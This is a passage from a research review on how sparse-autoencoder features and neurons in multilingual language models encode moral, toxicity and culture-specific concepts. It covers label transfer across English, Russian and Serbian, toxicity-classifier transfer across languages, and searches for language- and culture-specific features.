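Researchers can also easily find separate directions when they have sorted the sentences into categories beforehand, because almost any categories that differ in topic or wording would produce them. When Reblitz-Richardson instead let an algorithm group the activations of moral sentences without labels, the groups hardly matched the foundations, with agreement of at most 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. So researchers can find distinctions between the foundations in a model, but these are not the main way the model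 arranges moral sentences.

The two studies also differ on which foundations are close to each other. In OLMo-2 1B, care and sanctity were the most consistent pair, but Yu and colleagues found sanctity far from the other foundations in 12 of their 14 models. Neither study reproduced the theory's division between foundations that protect individuals and those that bind groups together. Reblitz-Richardson's test could hardly have confirmed that division, because there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in ten.

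The choice of sentences may explain some of this disagreement. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the directions for OLMo-2 7B from 30 of the original Moral Foundations Vignettes and compared them with directions from the Claude-generated sentences. The two directions for the same foundation had a similarity of only 0.07 to 0.21. Directions for different foundations within one set were more similar, at 0.41 for the Claude-generated sentences and up to 0.62 for the vignettes. Small samples and a shared set of neutral sentences raise the similarities within a set, but the difference is still large.

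Two sets of English sentences can give quite different directions for "care". If a direction from Persian scenarios differed from an English one by the same amount, the difference could come from the choice of sentences rather than from culture. A study that compares languages should first measure how much directions vary between sets of sentences in one language.

Reblitz-Richardson also tested 300 dilemmas in which two foundations conflict, such as a nurse who breaks the rules to relieve a dying patient's pain. The directions for the two foundations accounted for only about 12% of a dilemma's own direction, compared with 4% for unrelated foundations. The remainder may represent the conflict itself or the more story-like style of these sentences. Qeirat also involves several foundations, so adding up the directions for loyalty, authority and purity would probably approximate it poorly.

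### Names for features

To name a chosen feature, researchers usually read the texts that activate it most and describe what those texts have in common. When there are thousands of features, they have a language model do this. Yu and colleagues searched 50,000 documents from FineWeb, a collection of English web pages, and gave GPT-5.1 the passages that most activated each feature. The model wrote a five-to-ten-word label for each feature and assigned it to one of the five foundations or to "none". Five people familiar with the theory then checked the features that GPT-5.1 had assigned to a foundation and corrected about 8% of the interpretations.

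This form has no category for a local harm concept. A qeirat feature would have to count as loyalty, authority or another foundation, or as not moral. It might not reach this step, because few or no passages in FineWeb would activate a feature that responds only to Persian text.

Some of the published labels fit their moral foundations only loosely. GPT-5.1 assigned a feature for the strength of evidence in scientific studies to fairness, and one for mentions of assistants and their job titles to authority. It labeled a sanctity feature in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B "Christian children's religious and moral education". This label does not indicate whether the feature also responds to Hindu rules about food and touch.

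GPT-5.1 did not identify any loyalty features with high confidence. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of documents rather than to a lack of such features in the models. A failure to find features for local concepts may have the same cause, since these concepts are much rarer than loyalty on English web pages.

### A test with English, Russian and Serbian

A feature labeled "diseases" should be active on a sentence about diseases in any language the model understands. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A simple rule converts one alphabet into the other without loss, so a sentence can appear in either script with exactly the same words.

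The test used 300 sentences from news, travel guides and children's books, with professional translations into Russian and Serbian. Software converted the Serbian translations from Cyrillic to Latin script. Claude wrote a paraphrase of every English sentence and translated it into Russian and Serbian. Native speakers accepted 96% of the English paraphrases, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian without changes, and corrected the rest. The test also paired each sentence with an unrelated one of similar length.

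Karne ran all these texts through Google's Gemma-3-27B and recorded which SAE features were active at the last token. For two texts with sets of active features *A* and *B*, the overlap is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The table gives the averages over all 62 layers.

| Texts compared | What differs | Average overlap |
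|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | script | 0.73 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | language | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | script, wording and language | 0.39 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | all of these and the meaning | 0.13 |

The overlap between an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase reached 0.57 in the lower middle layers. With about 22 active features per text, an overlap of 0.57 means that about 16 are shared, and 0.13 means about 5. Many features therefore respond to meaning across languages, which agrees with the earlier evidence that languages share features mainly in the middle layers. The pattern was similar with larger SAEs and with Llama-3.1-8B, although the overlaps were lower in Llama.

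Karne then tested the labels of individual features, using only features that were active on both the English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, which suggests that they respond to the content. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, where Claude Sonnet had written them based on the texts that most activated each feature. Karne discarded labels about spelling, formatting or a particular language, which left labels such as "political leaders" and "musical instruments".

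For each version of a sentence, the miss rate is the share of cases in which the feature was inactive:

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{feature–sentence pairs with an inactive feature}}{\text{all feature–sentence pairs}}$$

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic rate divided by Latin rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
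| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the average rate for the two Serbian scripts was 30.1%, about four times the English rate. The English rate fell in later layers while the Serbian rate rose, so checking only in English would make these features seem to become more reliable. Labels from Gemini Flash Lite gave nearly the same ratios between the scripts, and the order of languages was the same in two smaller Gemma models.

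The comparison with English is somewhat biased against Serbian. Karne chose features that were active on the English sentence, which favors a paraphrase of that sentence. Karne acknowledges that the true gap between the languages may therefore be smaller. The comparison between the two scripts doesn't have this problem, because neither script was used to choose the features.

Some misses occur in sentences that don't contain the concept in the feature's label, so they aren't failures to recognise it. Karne examined 60 misses by hand. The label described the feature's most activating texts at least partly in 92% of cases, but the missed sentence contained the concept in only 58%. One feature labelled "access to resources" had responded to the English and Russian versions of a sentence about flush toilets in ancient cities. In such cases, the label covered only part of what the feature responds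 to. Another, more general feature may also have been active in place of the missing one, so a miss doesn't prove that the model lost the content.

Karne suggests that labelling systems should take their examples from several languages, or flag features that respond inconsistently to translations. Neither measure would reveal a feature whose boundaries match those of an English concept if all the examples were translated from English.

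### The gap between the two scripts

Scarce training text is the most plausible reason for the Serbian results. English is the main language of 40% to 45% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, compared with 6% to 7% for Russian and less than 0.3% for Serbian. According to a 2016 estimate, Serbian speakers online use the Latin script about 70% of the time, which makes Serbian Cyrillic the rarest of the four forms. The miss rates rise as the text gets scarcer, averaging 10% for English, 15% for Russian, 22% for Serbian in Latin script and 26% for Serbian in Cyrillic.

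The nine-point gap between the scripts at layer 53 is a coverage effect. Culture cannot explain it, because the two versions of a sentence have the same words in the same order, and Serbian speakers understand "disease" or "political leader" the same way in both. People may use the scripts on different occasions, and the model may have seen different kinds of text in each, but that would also be a fact about its training text.

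Part of this effect may come from how the model splits words into tokens. Gemma uses about 1.2 tokens per word in English, 2.0 in Serbian Latin and 2.3 in Serbian Cyrillic. Karne found that differences in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the scripts, but did not run this check on the miss rates. Harrasse and colleagues had found a much stronger connection between split words and weak features.

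The larger gap between English and Serbian is harder to interpret, because the languages differ in other ways besides their share of the web. But the sentences were translations of news, travel advice and children's texts, which leave little room for disagreement about norms. Few of the published labels are about morality, so the exact rates may not apply to features for insults or unfairness.

Missing a third of the insults in Persian does not by itself show that a harm feature is culturally biased. A cultural difference would be more plausible if the misses matched differences in cultural norms, for example if the feature responded to Persian swear words but not to a stranger leering at someone's wife.

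## How well toxicity features found in English work in other languages

Karne tested features one at a time, but a content filter usually combines several. A developer with labelled examples only in English must choose these features in English and rely on transfer, which means applying features or classifiers found in one language to text in another. Three studies of transfer for toxic comments and hate speech all found large drops in performance for some languages. These drops are hard to interpret because people chose and labelled the test texts differently in each language.

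### Toxicity features in two Qwen models

In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba describes the SAEs of the same name, which it trained on its own models. The team used SAE features to build a toxicity filter for two of these models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. It had about 5,000 texts, half of them toxic, in each of 13 languages: English, German, Spanish, French, Italian, Russian, Ukrainian, Tatar, Hindi, Arabic, Amharic, Chinese and Japanese. It used 4,000 of the texts to choose features and the other 1,000 to test the filter.

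A feature fires on a text if it is active on at least one token. For each feature *f*, the team calculated how much more often it fires on toxic text than on clean text:

$$\Delta_f = P(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{toxic}) - P(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{clean})$$

The filter consists of the one to ten highest-scoring features in a layer and flags a text as toxic if any of them fires. It needs no further training, and a moderator can trace every decision to a particular feature and word.

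An invented example shows how the score works. Suppose a researcher has 100 toxic and 100 clean comments in Hindi, and four features fire on them as follows:

| Feature | Toxic comments | Clean comments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| swear words | 70 | 4 | 0.66 |
| angry tone | 60 | 25 | 0.35 |
| addressing the reader as "you" | 80 | 65 | 0.15 |
| caste slurs | 3 | 0 | 0.03 |

A filter with two features would use the ones for swear words and angry tone. The feature for caste slurs never fires on a clean comment, but it has the lowest score because few toxic comments contain such slurs. A feature's score can't be higher than the share of toxic texts on which it fires, so this method favours features for common kinds of abuse over features for rare, local kinds.

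The team measured accuracy with F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of flagged texts that are toxic, with recall *R*, the share of toxic texts that the filter flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In English, the best layer of each model had an F1 above 0.90. That is a good result for such a simple rule, although flagging every text would score 0.67 when half of the texts are toxic. The best layers were in the middle to late part of the models, and adding more than a few features helped little.

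The team then chose the top ten features separately in each language and compared the lists, using the same overlap measure as Karne. If the English and Hindi lists share five features, they contain 15 different features in total, so the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33. The overlap was highest between related languages, especially European ones, and much lower between distant ones. It was also highest in the middle layers, where earlier studies had found most shared features, and somewhat higher in the larger model.

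Finally, the team applied the English features unchanged to the other languages. The features worked well in several European languages, including Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic, an Ethiopian language with its own script. They transferred better and more evenly across languages in the larger model. These results slightly overstate how well the features transfer, because they come from whichever layer did best on each language's test texts.

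The Qwen team suggests using English features as a starting point for filters in other languages. But its results also support choosing features separately in each language from the start. Features chosen within a language using a tenth of the examples kept about 99% of their original performance, averaged over the 13 languages. A few hundred labelled texts in Amharic might therefore be more useful for an Amharic filter than thousands in English.

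### Classifiers on Gemma 2 features

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, used an earlier version of the same toxicity data with Google's Gemma 2 9B. They used every feature in a dictionary of either about 16,000 or about 131,000, rather than selecting a few. For each text, they added up each feature's activity over all tokens and recorded whether the total exceeded 1. They trained a simple classifier that gives every feature a weight, so some features can count as evidence against toxicity.

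The table gives F1 scores for the base model. The last column compares the 20 most important features in each language with the 20 most important in English.

| Test language | Trained on the same language | Trained on English | With translation into English | Feature overlap with English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.969 | – | – | – |
| Russian | 0.973 | 0.888 | 0.886 | 0.24 |
| Spanish | 0.926 | 0.768 | 0.771 | 0.21 |
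| German | 0.945 | 0.710 | 0.708 | 0.10 |
| Chinese | 0.856 | 0.592 | 0.593 | 0.06 |

Training and testing on the same language worked best in every case. Gallifant and colleagues report that transfer from English lowers performance by 15% to 20%, but their detailed results vary more widely, from a loss of 9 points in Russian to 26 in Chinese. An overlap of 0.24 means that about 8 of the 20 features are the same, and 0.06 means about 2.

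The paper's description of the data lists French where its results have German. The results are right, since TextDetox, which published the dataset, lists nine languages for the 2024 version, including German but not French. The Qwen team must have used a later version, because its 13 languages include French.

The SAE doesn't seem to cause the losses. The team also trained classifiers on the model's raw activations at the last token, and these did about as well on average across languages (0.792, against 0.794 for SAE features in the middle layer). If the SAE had discarded a general toxicity signal, the raw activations should have transferred better.

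Translation, the older way to transfer a classifier, didn't help either. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) describes how researchers used to translate either the training data into the new language or the new texts into the classifier's language. In Gallifant and colleagues' experiments, translation into English changed the scores by at most 0.003. A model usually handles English better than Chinese, so if it missed abuse in Chinese mainly for lack of Chinese training text, an English translation should have helped.

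This calls for caution because a machine translation may tone down an insult, which would cancel out any benefit. The paper also describes the translation experiment inconsistently, in one place as testing on translated texts and in another as training on them.

### Hate-speech classifiers in 14 languages

Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) studied hate speech in *When Does Hate Transfer?*. Most definitions limit hate speech to attacks on people because of characteristics such as religion or ethnicity. Their 14 languages include several that the SAE studies lack, such as Persian, Urdu, Bengali, Malay and Turkish. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B separately on labelled posts in each language, rather than using SAE features, and tested each of the 14 resulting classifiers in all 14 languages.

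Most classifiers did best in their own language, with F1 scores from 75 (Korean and Chinese) to 96 (English) out of 100. The English classifier scored 78 on French, 74 on Spanish and 69 on German, and the Chinese one scored only 38 on Arabic. But the Urdu classifier scored 85 on Hindi and 79 on Bengali, the same as the classifiers trained in those languages, and the Indonesian classifier scored 79 on Persian, compared with 80 for the Persian one. In earlier work, the team had found that Arabic and Indonesian were better sources for transfer to Persian than English was.

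Bokaei and colleagues compared these scores with three properties of the 182 pairs of different languages. Transfer was better between languages with similar structure (a correlation of 0.46) and between datasets from the same years (0.35), and slightly worse between datasets of different sizes (−0.19). Together, the three properties leave much of the variation unexplained. Indonesian and Persian, for example, belong to different language families, and the posts in their datasets were collected in different years.

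The team read some of the posts and found that detection of explicit hate transferred well even between very different languages. For example, the Persian classifier detected a French post that combined a racial insult with a wish for the victim's death. But the Urdu classifier often missed Bengali sarcasm that the Bengali classifier detected.

The Spanish classifier had trouble with a Chinese comment that disparaged women with a historical allusion, saying that a Tang emperor lost his good name through the Yang family. The Korean classifier did much better on comments of this kind. Bokaei and colleagues hypothesize from examples that shared culture may explain such cases, but they didn't measure this. Even if they are right, recognizing this comment as harmful doesn't require a local concept of harm. An English speaker who knew the story might also call it sexist, so the Spanish classifier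 may have lacked only the background knowledge.

### How people chose the toxic texts

Whether weak transfer can reveal a cultural difference depends on what "toxic" meant in each language's data. Both SAE studies used data from a competition in which programs rewrite rude texts politely. Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024*, define toxic texts for this purpose as those containing vulgar or profane wording, even if the message is harmless. For example, "What is this about?" counts as toxic if it includes a swear word. The definition excludes direct hateful insults to people or groups.

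The organisers also compiled the dataset that the SAE studies used, to train a classifier to score the competition entries. For each language, they took 2,500 toxic and 2,500 neutral texts from existing collections, apparently keeping their original labels. The collections differ a lot. The table shows where the organisers found toxic texts for the rewriting task and how they selected them. The texts in the toxicity dataset came largely from the same collections, but may not have gone through all of these filters.

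| Language | Source | Toxic texts |
|---|---|---|
| English | comments from a public toxicity-detection contest | labelled toxic or severely toxic |
| Russian | two collections of online comments | labelled toxic |
| Ukrainian | tweets | contain obscene words from a list |
| German | social media posts, mainly about politics | labelled offensive, toxic or hate speech |
| Hindi | social media posts | labelled offensive or profane |
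| Amharic | tweets | labelled offensive by native speakers |
| Chinese | social media comments on gender, race, region and LGBTQ issues | contain one to five toxic words and score highly on an automatic classifier |

*Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers found rude texts in the languages added in the later version. For French and Italian, they relied partly on Perspective API scores. For Japanese, they searched for words on a list. For Tatar, they used an anger classifier and lists of Tatar and Russian words, because Tatar speakers borrow many obscenities from Russian. If the toxicity dataset has the same bias, good transfer from English to French may partly reflect agreement with Perspective API rather than with French speakers.

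These data can't show that cultures differ in what they consider harmful, because the texts, the topics and the definition of toxicity all change with the language. To test for such a difference, speakers of different languages would have to judge the same acts under the same instructions. The *D3CODE* raters did judge the same comments, but all the comments were in English.

The labels may lower the score of a feature that detects a local kind of harm. When an Indian landlord asks a caller's surname to work out their caste, the question contains no vulgar word, so any such conversation in the Hindi data would probably be labelled neutral. A feature that recognised it as caste discrimination would then score lower for firing on a neutral text.

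The hate-speech datasets have similar problems, although Bokaei and colleagues consider most of their definitions broadly consistent. The Persian definition includes attacks on people for their political beliefs, social class or appearance, and the Urdu one includes profanity and insults in general. The English and French definitions are identical and refer to dehumanising people, typically those from minorities. The English classifier also transferred better to French than to Spanish or German, and the shared definition may have helped.

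Labels don't always follow the dataset's definitions. One Malay post labeled as hate complains that car drivers squeeze out motorcyclists and then act as if they hadn't noticed. This hardly fits the dataset's definition of hate as an attack on a group's dignity because of race, religion or a similar characteristic. A classifier trained on English would probably miss the post, but that error wouldn't be evidence about Malay norms.

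### Distance, coverage, labels and concepts

The Qwen team attributes the uneven transfer mainly to linguistic distance, which fits its results for Arabic, Chinese and Amharic. The sources of the data better explain the German results in Gemma. Transfer from English lowered scores by 24 points in German and only 9 in Russian, even though German is more closely related to English and uses the same alphabet. The English and Russian texts are online comments that somebody labelled toxic, whereas the German ones are mostly political posts from collections with several different labels.

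Languages with similar structure often share many words, and their speakers often live near one another and argue about the same events. So a correlation between structural similarity and transfer can't show which of these similarities matters for transfer.

The English features may plausibly transfer poorly to Amharic because the models saw too little Amharic text in training. Toloka's article on the competition, *Can LLMs eliminate toxicity in human and AI generated content?*, suggests that language models still have trouble representing Amharic text properly. This explanation is much weaker for Chinese, because the features also transferred poorly there even though the Qwen models presumably learned from a great deal of Chinese text.

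Scores from classifiers trained and tested on the same language help separate coverage from the other explanations. In Gemma, a classifier trained on Chinese scored 0.856 on Chinese texts, while one trained on English scored 0.969 on English texts. The 11-point gap may come from weaker coverage of Chinese or from noisier labels. Using the English-trained classifier on Chinese texts lowered the score by another 26 points, although the model and the dictionary of features were the same.

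The model has therefore learned, and the SAE has extracted, most of what distinguishes toxic from neutral text in the Chinese data. Either the relevant features aren't shared with English, or they are shared but follow English boundaries. Coverage could still explain part of the 26 points. If a shared feature for insults fires only weakly in Chinese, as many features did in Serbian, a classifier trained on Chinese can make up for this with Chinese-specific features, while one trained on English can't.

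An experiment by Bokaei and colleagues suggests that labels conflict between languages. They trained a single classifier on 1,000 hateful and 1,000 other posts from each of the 14 languages. It scored 67 on Persian, down from 80 for the separate Persian classifier, which had been trained on only slightly more Persian text. When they combined Persian with only Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian, the score rose to 83. A lack of Persian text therefore can't explain the drop. It probably happened because posts resembling those labelled hateful in Persian had a different label in other languages.

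Such a conflict could come from the written definitions, the topics in each dataset, or real disagreement about what is hateful. Only the last would be evidence of a local concept of harm. The three studies therefore give good evidence that English features and labels are an unreliable guide to toxicity data in other languages, but very little evidence about why speakers of those languages take offence.

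### Test sets translated from English

Translating a single English test set into every language would remove the differences in labels and topics. Researchers often do this with harmful requests to chatbots. On these prompts, the internal signals behind a model's refusals have looked much alike across languages. However, translated prompts can't reveal a local harm concept, because an English-speaking author chose which acts to include.

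To see why, let *L* be the acts that local speakers consider harmful, and *E* the acts that the English-speaking author considers harmful. The share of locally harmful acts that a filter catches is

$$P(\text{caught} \mid L) = P(E \mid L)\,P(\text{caught} \mid E \text{ and } L) + P(\text{not } E \mid L)\,P(\text{caught} \mid L \text{ but not } E)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the test's author would recognise 80% of the locally harmful acts as harmful, and that the filter catches 95% of these but only 10% of the rest. The filter then catches 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.78, or 78% of what local speakers consider harmful. The translated test would show about 95%, because its harmful prompts include only acts the author would recognise. More prompts or better translators wouldn't correct this, and the test provides no estimate of what share of harmful acts the author would miss or how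 many of those the filter catches.

Translated tests can also penalise a model for getting local norms right. A test written in English might count the Moroccan trader's varying prices as unfair treatment. If Wierzbicka is right that Moroccan buyers accept them, a model that agreed with those buyers would be marked wrong, and its developers might then train it to give the English test's answer.

Translated tests are still useful for measuring coverage. When the content stays the same, a lower score in one language is more likely to come from the model's weaker grasp of that language, provided the translation is accurate and speakers of both languages would judge the content alike. This is why the comparison of Serbian scripts worked. But abuse is particularly hard to translate accurately. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for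 Multilingual Language Models*, note that translation systems can introduce toxic content or obscure it, and advise against treating translation as neutral.

Some researchers use transcreation instead, in which people adapt a text to the local setting rather than translating it closely. Dan and colleagues describe RTP-LX, a collection of such prompts in 28 languages, which native speakers labelled for harms such as bias, insults and microaggressions. Their labels can show that a prompt is more offensive in one language than in another, which translated labels can't. But adapting an English prompt about a rude neighbour will rarely produce a story about violated qeirat, so somebody who knows the concept has to write or find one.

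## What language-specific and culture-specific features encode

A classifier trained on Chinese comments can use features that are active only in Chinese, but one trained on English comments can't. If a model has a feature for *bu daode* or *qeirat* that it doesn't share across languages, that feature should be among the language-specific ones. Several teams have searched for language-specific features, and for features tied to a culture rather than a language. They have mostly found features for grammar, scripts and the names of countries.

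### Activation rates and entropy

Many searches use language activation probability entropy (LAPE), a score that researchers first developed for neurons, the individual units inside a model's layers. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* adapted it to SAE features and calls the result SAE-LAPE. Like the score that Harrasse and colleagues used, SAE-LAPE calculates each language's share of a feature's activity and then the entropy of those shares. It starts with the feature's activation rate, the proportion of tokens in a language on which the feature is active. A search for language-specific features looks for low entropy instead of high. Here is an invented example with three languages:

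| Feature | English rate | German rate | Persian rate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| commas | 5% | 5% | 5% | 1.10 |
| insults | 0.04% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.97 |
| Persian word endings | 0.1% | 0.1% | 20% | 0.06 |
| qeirat | 0% | 0% | 0.001% | 0 |

With three languages, the highest possible entropy is ln 3, or 1.10. Persian accounts for 20/20.2, or 0.99, of the word-ending feature's activity, so that feature's entropy is close to zero. The qeirat feature is active only in Persian, so its entropy is zero, the best possible score.

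However, a feature that was active only once, on a Persian typing error, would also score 0. To exclude such features, SAE-LAPE keeps only those that are active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the text examples in some language. It then classifies a feature as specific to that language if the feature's activation rate in every other language is less than half as high. The feature for word endings could pass this test, but the qeirat feature is active on only one token in 100,000, which is 10,000 times below the 10% threshold. Most texts in any language don't mention harm, so this method would discard practically every harm feature, whether the harm is local or not.

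### 540 features in a small Llama model

In Llama 3.2 1B, SAE-LAPE found 540 language-specific features across 15 languages, out of about two million features in total. GPT-4.1 described each one from the 40 passages that most activated it. Nearly all the descriptions are about linguistic form. In early layers, the features respond to suffixes, word stems and short function words. In later layers, they respond to whole phrases and sometimes to style. For example, one English feature responds to casual conversation, and another to formal prose with dates and lists.

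A few descriptions mention something more cultural. GPT-4.1 described two Korean features as recognising King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. Other features responded to the word "Thailand" in Thai, "Brazil" in Portuguese and "Pakistan" in Hindi. But these labels can cover only a small part of what the features respond to. To pass the filter, each of the two Korean features had to be active in at least 98% of the Korean examples, and that many examples can't all have been about King Sejong or the alphabet. The features are probably active on ordinary Korean too, but most strongly on this topic.

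Some descriptions don't match the feature's language. The strongest examples for one Turkish-specific feature were verb endings in Romance languages, and GPT-4.1 described a Thai-specific feature in terms of politeness markers in Japanese and Korean.

The features that come closest to encoding a social norm respond to Korean honorifics and Japanese politeness markers. Speakers choose these forms according to the other person's rank and how well they know each other, and leaving one out can offend an elder. But a feature that responds to an honorific only shows that the model recognises the honorific. To represent the offence, a feature would have to respond when an honorific is missing from a conversation that calls for it. The study did not test whether any feature does this.

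Suppressing one language's features made Llama much worse at predicting text in that language and usually had less effect on other languages. However, on XWinograd, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, suppressing the English features in all layers reduced English accuracy from 81% to 52%, and suppressing the Japanese features reduced it just as much. When the researchers suppressed features only in the layers between the first three and the last two, English accuracy stayed at about 81% in both cases. So the language-specific features in those layers seem to matter little for understanding these sentences, although a pronoun test can't show whether the model has lost a moral concept.

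### Tiny Aya and the base rate

Llama 3.2 officially supports eight languages, while Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere's research arm, Cohere Labs, was built for more than 70. *Inside Tiny Aya*, by the independent researcher Farseen Shaikh and two teammates in Cohere Labs' open-science programme, describes sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for four versions of Tiny Aya. Each SAE has 16,384 features and was trained on a balanced mixture of 61 languages. The team tested the SAEs on about 1,000 sentences translated into all 61 languages.

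The average number of features active per token varied greatly by language, with about 645 in Irish, 143 in English and 90 in Gujarati. The way the tokenizer splits words doesn't explain the overall pattern, and Shaikh's team doesn't know what does.

This creates a problem for any score based on activation rates. A typical feature is active more often in Irish than in Gujarati, so it can look Irish even if it has no special connection with Irish. The solution is to divide a feature's rate *r* in each language *k* by the average rate of all features in that language, written with a bar, before calculating the shares:

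$$\tilde{p}_k = \frac{r_k / \bar{r}_k}{\sum_j r_j / \bar{r}_j}$$

The next table applies this to two invented features, using the real average rates for Tiny Aya (645 active features out of 16,384, or 3.9%). A feature counts as specific to a language if that language has a share of at least 60%, the threshold the team used.

| | Irish | English | Gujarati |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate of all features | 3.9% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
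| **Feature A:** rate | 3.9% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| share before correction | 73% | 16% | 10% |
| share after correction | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| **Feature B:** rate | 2.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| share before correction | 44% | 11% | 44% |
| share after correction | 11% | 12% | 77% |

Before the correction, Feature A counts as Irish even though it is average in every respect. Feature B looks half Irish and half Gujarati, but the correction shows that it is unusually active only for Gujarati. With 61 languages instead of three, an average feature would be well below 60% Irish, but the bias would still favour Irish.

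On the real data, the correction reduced the number of language-specific features in the main version of Tiny Aya from 941, of which 752 were Irish, to 226, or about 1.4% of the dictionary. About 76% of features were universal, meaning that they were active across many scripts and languages, 6% were specific to one script, and the rest were mixed.

Even after the correction, Irish had 93 of the 226 language-specific features, and Irish and Welsh together had about half. Forty of the 61 languages had one or none. The features the team checked by hand respond to things like a Javanese relative pronoun, German pronouns and particles, and Nepali verb endings. Automatic labels were less reliable. For example, a feature labeled as Japanese politeness was most active on part of a Tamil word.

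The 76% figure depends partly on the number of active features per token. The SAEs trained with 64 but had about 140 in the test, and the additional weak activations make some features look more universal than they are. A more serious limitation for harm concepts is that the test sentences have the same content in every language, so a concept that appears only in text by Javanese or Nepali writers could not activate any feature.

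The SAEs' training text also included none of six African languages (Hausa, Igbo, Shona, Wolof, Xhosa and Zulu), so the lack of a feature for a Zulu concept would not show whether Tiny Aya had learned it.

Shaikh's team also checked whether language-specific features reflect the quality of an answer. Tiny Aya had written, in faultless Thai, that Ayutthaya, the former royal capital of Thailand, was an Indian television actress. Across 30 Thai answers, the activity of Thai features had almost no correlation with quality (0.05). A moderate correlation is still possible with so few answers, but these features don't seem to depend much on whether the model has learned facts about Thailand.

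Base rates differ in other models too, and not always in the same direction. *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* (Sin, Huseynov and Zhang, 2025) compared ten languages in Gemma-2-2B and found that activations were up to 26% lower in languages with less training text, such as Malayalam and Marathi. This difference comes from the amount of training text, and it could make a shared feature look more English than it is.

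### Script, strength and function

A low entropy score shows that a feature is active mainly in a few languages, but not why. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) examined whether units selected in this way represent a language as such or only surface cues and, as its title states, found that they encode script more than linguistic structure. Whether a feature looks language-specific also depends on which languages are compared. A feature for the Arabic script would look specific to Persian in a comparison with English and German, but not if the comparison included Arabic and Urdu.

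LAPE also treats activation as either on or off. Suppose a feature for insults is active on the same share of tokens in English and Persian, but five times as strongly on Persian insults to a man's sister. Its entropy would be as high as possible, so LAPE would not detect the difference. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full range of activation values instead. Switching off the neurons it selected harmed performance in the intended language up to 4.9 times as much per neuron, without harming performance in other languages.

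Le and Li (2026) object in *CRANE* that a neuron can be active mostly in one language without being important for that language. They select neurons by the effect of switching them off. In English, Chinese and Vietnamese, this was more precise than using activation to identify the neurons that a language depends on.

The method may also affect where researchers find language-specific features. Earlier studies mostly reported them in the first and last layers, while SAE-LAPE found them in the middle to late layers. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) reports them throughout the model.

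### Culture neurons in six languages

People who share a language don't necessarily share a culture, so some researchers have tried to separate the two inside a model. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Namazifard and Galke, 2025) does this for English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. It studies neurons rather than SAE features, in four models from Meta, Alibaba and Google.

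First, they ran each model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language and kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy as language neurons. To find culture neurons, they repeated the procedure with 10 million tokens per culture from MUREL, a collection they compiled from 69 datasets. Finally, they removed any of a culture's neurons that were also neurons of its language. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained, which the researchers call "pure" culture neurons.

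Namazifard and Galke tested the neurons by switching them off and measuring how much worse the model predicted new text from MUREL. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off the pure culture neurons had about 76.3% of the effect of switching off all the culture neurons. The damage was mostly limited to the intended culture, and switching off a similar number of random neurons had almost no effect. They conclude that models store much of their cultural knowledge separately from language.

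MUREL is more promising for this question than translated news. It contains proverbs, idioms, irony, poetry and slang, along with datasets on moral norms and statements based on values surveys, such as "Family is important in my life". Some of its Persian texts could well involve family honour.

However, the two sets of neurons came from different kinds of text. Spoken Persian has verb forms that are rare in an encyclopedia. A neuron that responds to them might not be active often enough on Wikipedia to count as a Persian-language neuron, but could easily be among the neurons most specific to Persian in MUREL. The subtraction would then leave it among the pure culture neurons, even though it represents grammar. The 1% cut-off adds to the problem, because a neuron that only just misses the language set also counts as pure.

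Switching the neurons off doesn't resolve this, because the test text also came from MUREL. Neurons that encode slang or verse would also matter for predicting slang or verse. A stronger test would use informal Persian about something culturally neutral, such as a broken washing machine, and English text about Iranian customs. Neurons that encode only culture should matter for the English text but not for the Persian.

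Persian and Danish also had more neurons of both kinds than English. Namazifard and Galke suggest that models devote more of their capacity to languages with less training text. But the Irish features in Tiny Aya suggest that some languages may activate more neurons in general, which the entropy scores for neurons don't correct for. The study measured the effect of whole groups of neurons, so it can't show that any of them represents a particular norm.

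### Features selected by naming a country

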